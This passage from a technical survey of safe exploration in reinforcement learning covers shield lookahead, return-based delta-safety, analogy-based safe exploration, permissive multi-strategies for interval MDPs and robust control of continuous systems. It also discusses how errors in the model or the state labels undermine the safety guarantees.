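How many steps the shield looks ahead also matters. In crossroads, the learner starts by choosing between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, which it then follows for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the learner took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps, the shield blocked that road. A steady risk that totals less than 5% over 75 steps could not reach 40% over 100, so most of the danger presumably comes near the end. In gravity, increasing the lookahead from six steps to 200 reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

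### Being able to return

Shields need a list of unsafe states. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) instead defines safety as the ability to go back. Some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter, can't be undone, yet many exploration methods assume that the learner can eventually reach any state from any other. An exploration policy is $\delta$-safe if the learner, when recalled at a random time, can get home with probability at least $\delta$.

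They use a probability distribution over models rather than intervals. In one of their examples, the way back is through either an upper or a lower passage, and the learner doesn't know which. Each possible model has a return policy, but the learner can't tell which one to follow, so the definition of safety requires a single return policy for all models. Another example shows that averaging the models gives the wrong answer about the way home, as it did earlier for repeated falls. If a gate is either always open or always locked, with equal probability, a robot that keeps trying always gets through in the average model but only half the time in reality.

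Deciding whether a $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore plan in the average model but subtract a penalty for uncertain transitions:

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\;\bar P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the average of the possible probabilities $P$. This gives a lower bound on the probability of returning. If the gate is open with probability 0.9, the penalty is 0.18 per attempt. The bound $v$ satisfies $v=0.9-0.18+0.1\,v$, so $v=0.8$. The true probability is 0.9, so the method overstates the chance of being stranded by a factor of two. It can then find a return policy and an exploration policy by solving two tractable planning problems.

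They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover that can drive down steep slopes but can't climb more than 5 degrees. It explored an area of 2 by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The measure of success is how much uncertainty about the terrain it removed:

| Safety level $\delta$ | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 |

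Caution also helped the rover explore, since without constraints it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the 0.98 constraint to the average model did as badly as the unconstrained one. The cautious rover avoided the deadlock because it could measure heights from a distance and learn about a slope before driving down it.

The risk over the whole exploration can exceed $1-\delta$, because the published algorithm replans after every step and treats the current state as the new home. Each plan may carry a risk of up to $1-\delta$, and these risks can add up.

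### Practising on similar states

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, require that, with high probability, the learner never takes a dangerous action during training. They explain that a high probability of safety at each step isn't enough, because an accident becomes certain over a long enough run. This is true if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive number.

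Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) uses data from safe actions to learn about similar risky ones, much as a tightrope walker practises on a rope close to the ground. For any two state-action pairs, the designer supplies a matching of their next states and a limit $\Delta$ on the total distance between their transition probabilities. For two identical ropes at different heights, $\Delta=0$, so data from the low rope also narrow the confidence set for the high one.

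ASE starts with a set of state-action pairs that the designer knows to be safe. It adds a new pair only if it can show that every possible next state has a safe path back to this set. It rules out a dangerous next state once the upper confidence limit for that transition falls below $\tau$. Like $p_{\min}$ earlier, $\tau$ is a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

The method also saves effort by using an optimistic policy, as MBIE does. If every state this policy may visit is in the safe set, the learner follows it. Otherwise, the learner takes safe actions that help determine whether the state-action pairs missing from the set are safe.

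Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learner stays safe and takes only a polynomial number of steps that are clearly worse than the best safe policy. The proof needs strong assumptions. The designer must know all the rewards, negative rewards must mark every dangerous action, and the learner must be able to travel between safe states fairly quickly. Whenever the learner could safely add an action, each step on the way back must also resemble one it can already practise, with $\Delta\le\tau/4$.

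In a grid world and a platform game, ASE never reached an unsafe state. MBIE reached 85 unsafe states on average in the grid world and 83 in the game, while R-max reached 5,016 and 542.

This kind of safety allows no known risk. In the deadlock example, ASE would never use the action, because its failure probability is at least 0.01. ASE suits problems where a risk-free route exists and the learner only has to find it.

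### Keeping as many actions as possible

A shield should leave the learner enough actions to find a good policy. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) compute the largest safe set of actions, which they call a multi-strategy, in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*. A multi-strategy allows one or more actions in each state, and every policy that uses only those actions satisfies the requirement for all probabilities within the intervals.

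At the 20 junctions, a total limit of 0.10 leaves room for two shortcuts. The budget shield lets the robot choose where to take them as it goes. A multi-strategy has no memory, so it has to fix the two junctions in advance. Any two are equally good because the objective only counts actions. Huynh and colleagues suggest weighting the actions if a designer cares more about some than others.

The computation is a mixed-integer linear program. A variable $y_{s,a}$ is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 if not, and $x_s$ is an upper bound on the risk from $s$. The program maximises the sum of all $y_{s,a}$ subject to

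$$x_s\ge\sum_{s'}p(s')\,x_{s'}-M(1-y_{s,a})$$

for every corner $p$ of nature's set, with $x_s=1$ in unsafe states, at least one action in each state and $x$ at most the limit in the initial state. The large constant $M$ switches off the constraint for actions that the multi-strategy doesn't allow. Sorting can't find nature's choice here, because the values $x_{s'}$ are themselves unknown. A second version of the program uses linear-programming duality to express the worst case without listing every corner.

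The robust policy from ordinary synthesis keeps one action per state, which in 12 test models was 24% to 50% of the actions in states with a choice. The multi-strategies kept 67% to almost 100%. Duality helps when actions have many possible outcomes. In an aircraft model with 640 states, it cut the constraints from 2.8 million to 60,000 and the time from 145 seconds to 4. When actions have few outcomes, listing the corners is faster. It took 3 seconds on a model with 113,036 states, but 43 minutes on a vehicle model with only 567.

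This method keeps the intervals fixed, so it doesn't resolve the deadlock. But a learner may switch between the permitted actions at every step, because the constraints hold for each action separately.

### Continuous systems

To model a car as an interval MDP, a designer divides its position, speed and steering angle into cells, as in Cartpole, and each probability interval covers every starting point within a cell. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) also let each action stand for a range of control inputs, and the interval covers every input in that range.

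A planner computes the robust policy for this interval MDP before the system runs. For each cell, the policy gives a range of inputs, and the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely holds whichever of them the controller uses. Riccardi and colleagues choose among them with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead to minimize an objective function, applies the first input and plans again. If the controller's approximate model yields no solution, it can apply any input in the range and keep the guarantee.

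Wider ranges give the controller more freedom but also widen the intervals. The table shows two of the test systems, with costs averaged over 100 simulations:

| System | Range around each input | Guaranteed probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | None | 0.991 | 192.8 |
| | ±0.1 | 0.987 | 91.0 |
| | ±0.2 | 0.744 | 92.4 |
| Car with steering | None | 0.997 | 1,770.7 |
| | ±0.15 and ±0.3 | 0.992 | 1,729.7 |
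| | ±0.2 and ±0.4 | 0.121 | 1,909.2 |

The mountain car's cost fell by more than half while its guarantee fell by 0.004, but the steered car's cost fell by only 2%. Beyond a certain width of the input range, the guarantee collapses and the cost rises again. The controller needed about 7 seconds per step for the mountain car, which is too slow for many real vehicles. The method also requires a known model of the motion and the noise. A learning algorithm could replace the controller, since the guarantee covers every input in the range.

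### When the model or the labels are wrong

These guarantees no longer hold if the true MDP lies outside the set. Suppose the interval for a shortcut's risk runs from 0.01 to 0.03 but the true risk is 0.2. With a limit of 0.05, the shield allows the shortcut every time the learner chooses it. Statistical intervals make such errors rare but don't limit their consequences. If all the intervals are correct with probability 0.95 and a budget shield keeps the risk of a run below 0.05, the overall chance of an accident may be as high as 0.0975.

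If an interval puts the probability of an accident too low, the learner uses the action, and the resulting accidents eventually correct the estimate. If the interval is too high, the shield blocks the action, so the learner gets no data to correct it. A transition missing from the designer's graph is worse than an interval that is too low, because the model then gives the accident zero probability, and recomputing the intervals on the same graph doesn't add the missing transition.

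Better intervals don't fix mislabelled states. If the designer forgets to mark a second stairwell as unsafe, the shield will allow a route straight into it, even if the interval MDP contains the true probabilities. Marking a harmless state as unsafe reduces reward rather than safety, because it only blocks more actions.

In a continuous system, a cell may be partly safe and partly unsafe. Riccardi and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, but they note that straight-sided cells can't match a circular region exactly. A designer can mark every cell that touches an unsafe region as unsafe, which keeps the guarantee valid but lowers the guaranteed probability.

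Moldovan and Abbeel's criterion would rule out the forgotten stairwell even without a label, provided that the model contains no way out of it. The criterion doesn't cover harm that leaves the robot able to drive home, such as running into a person.
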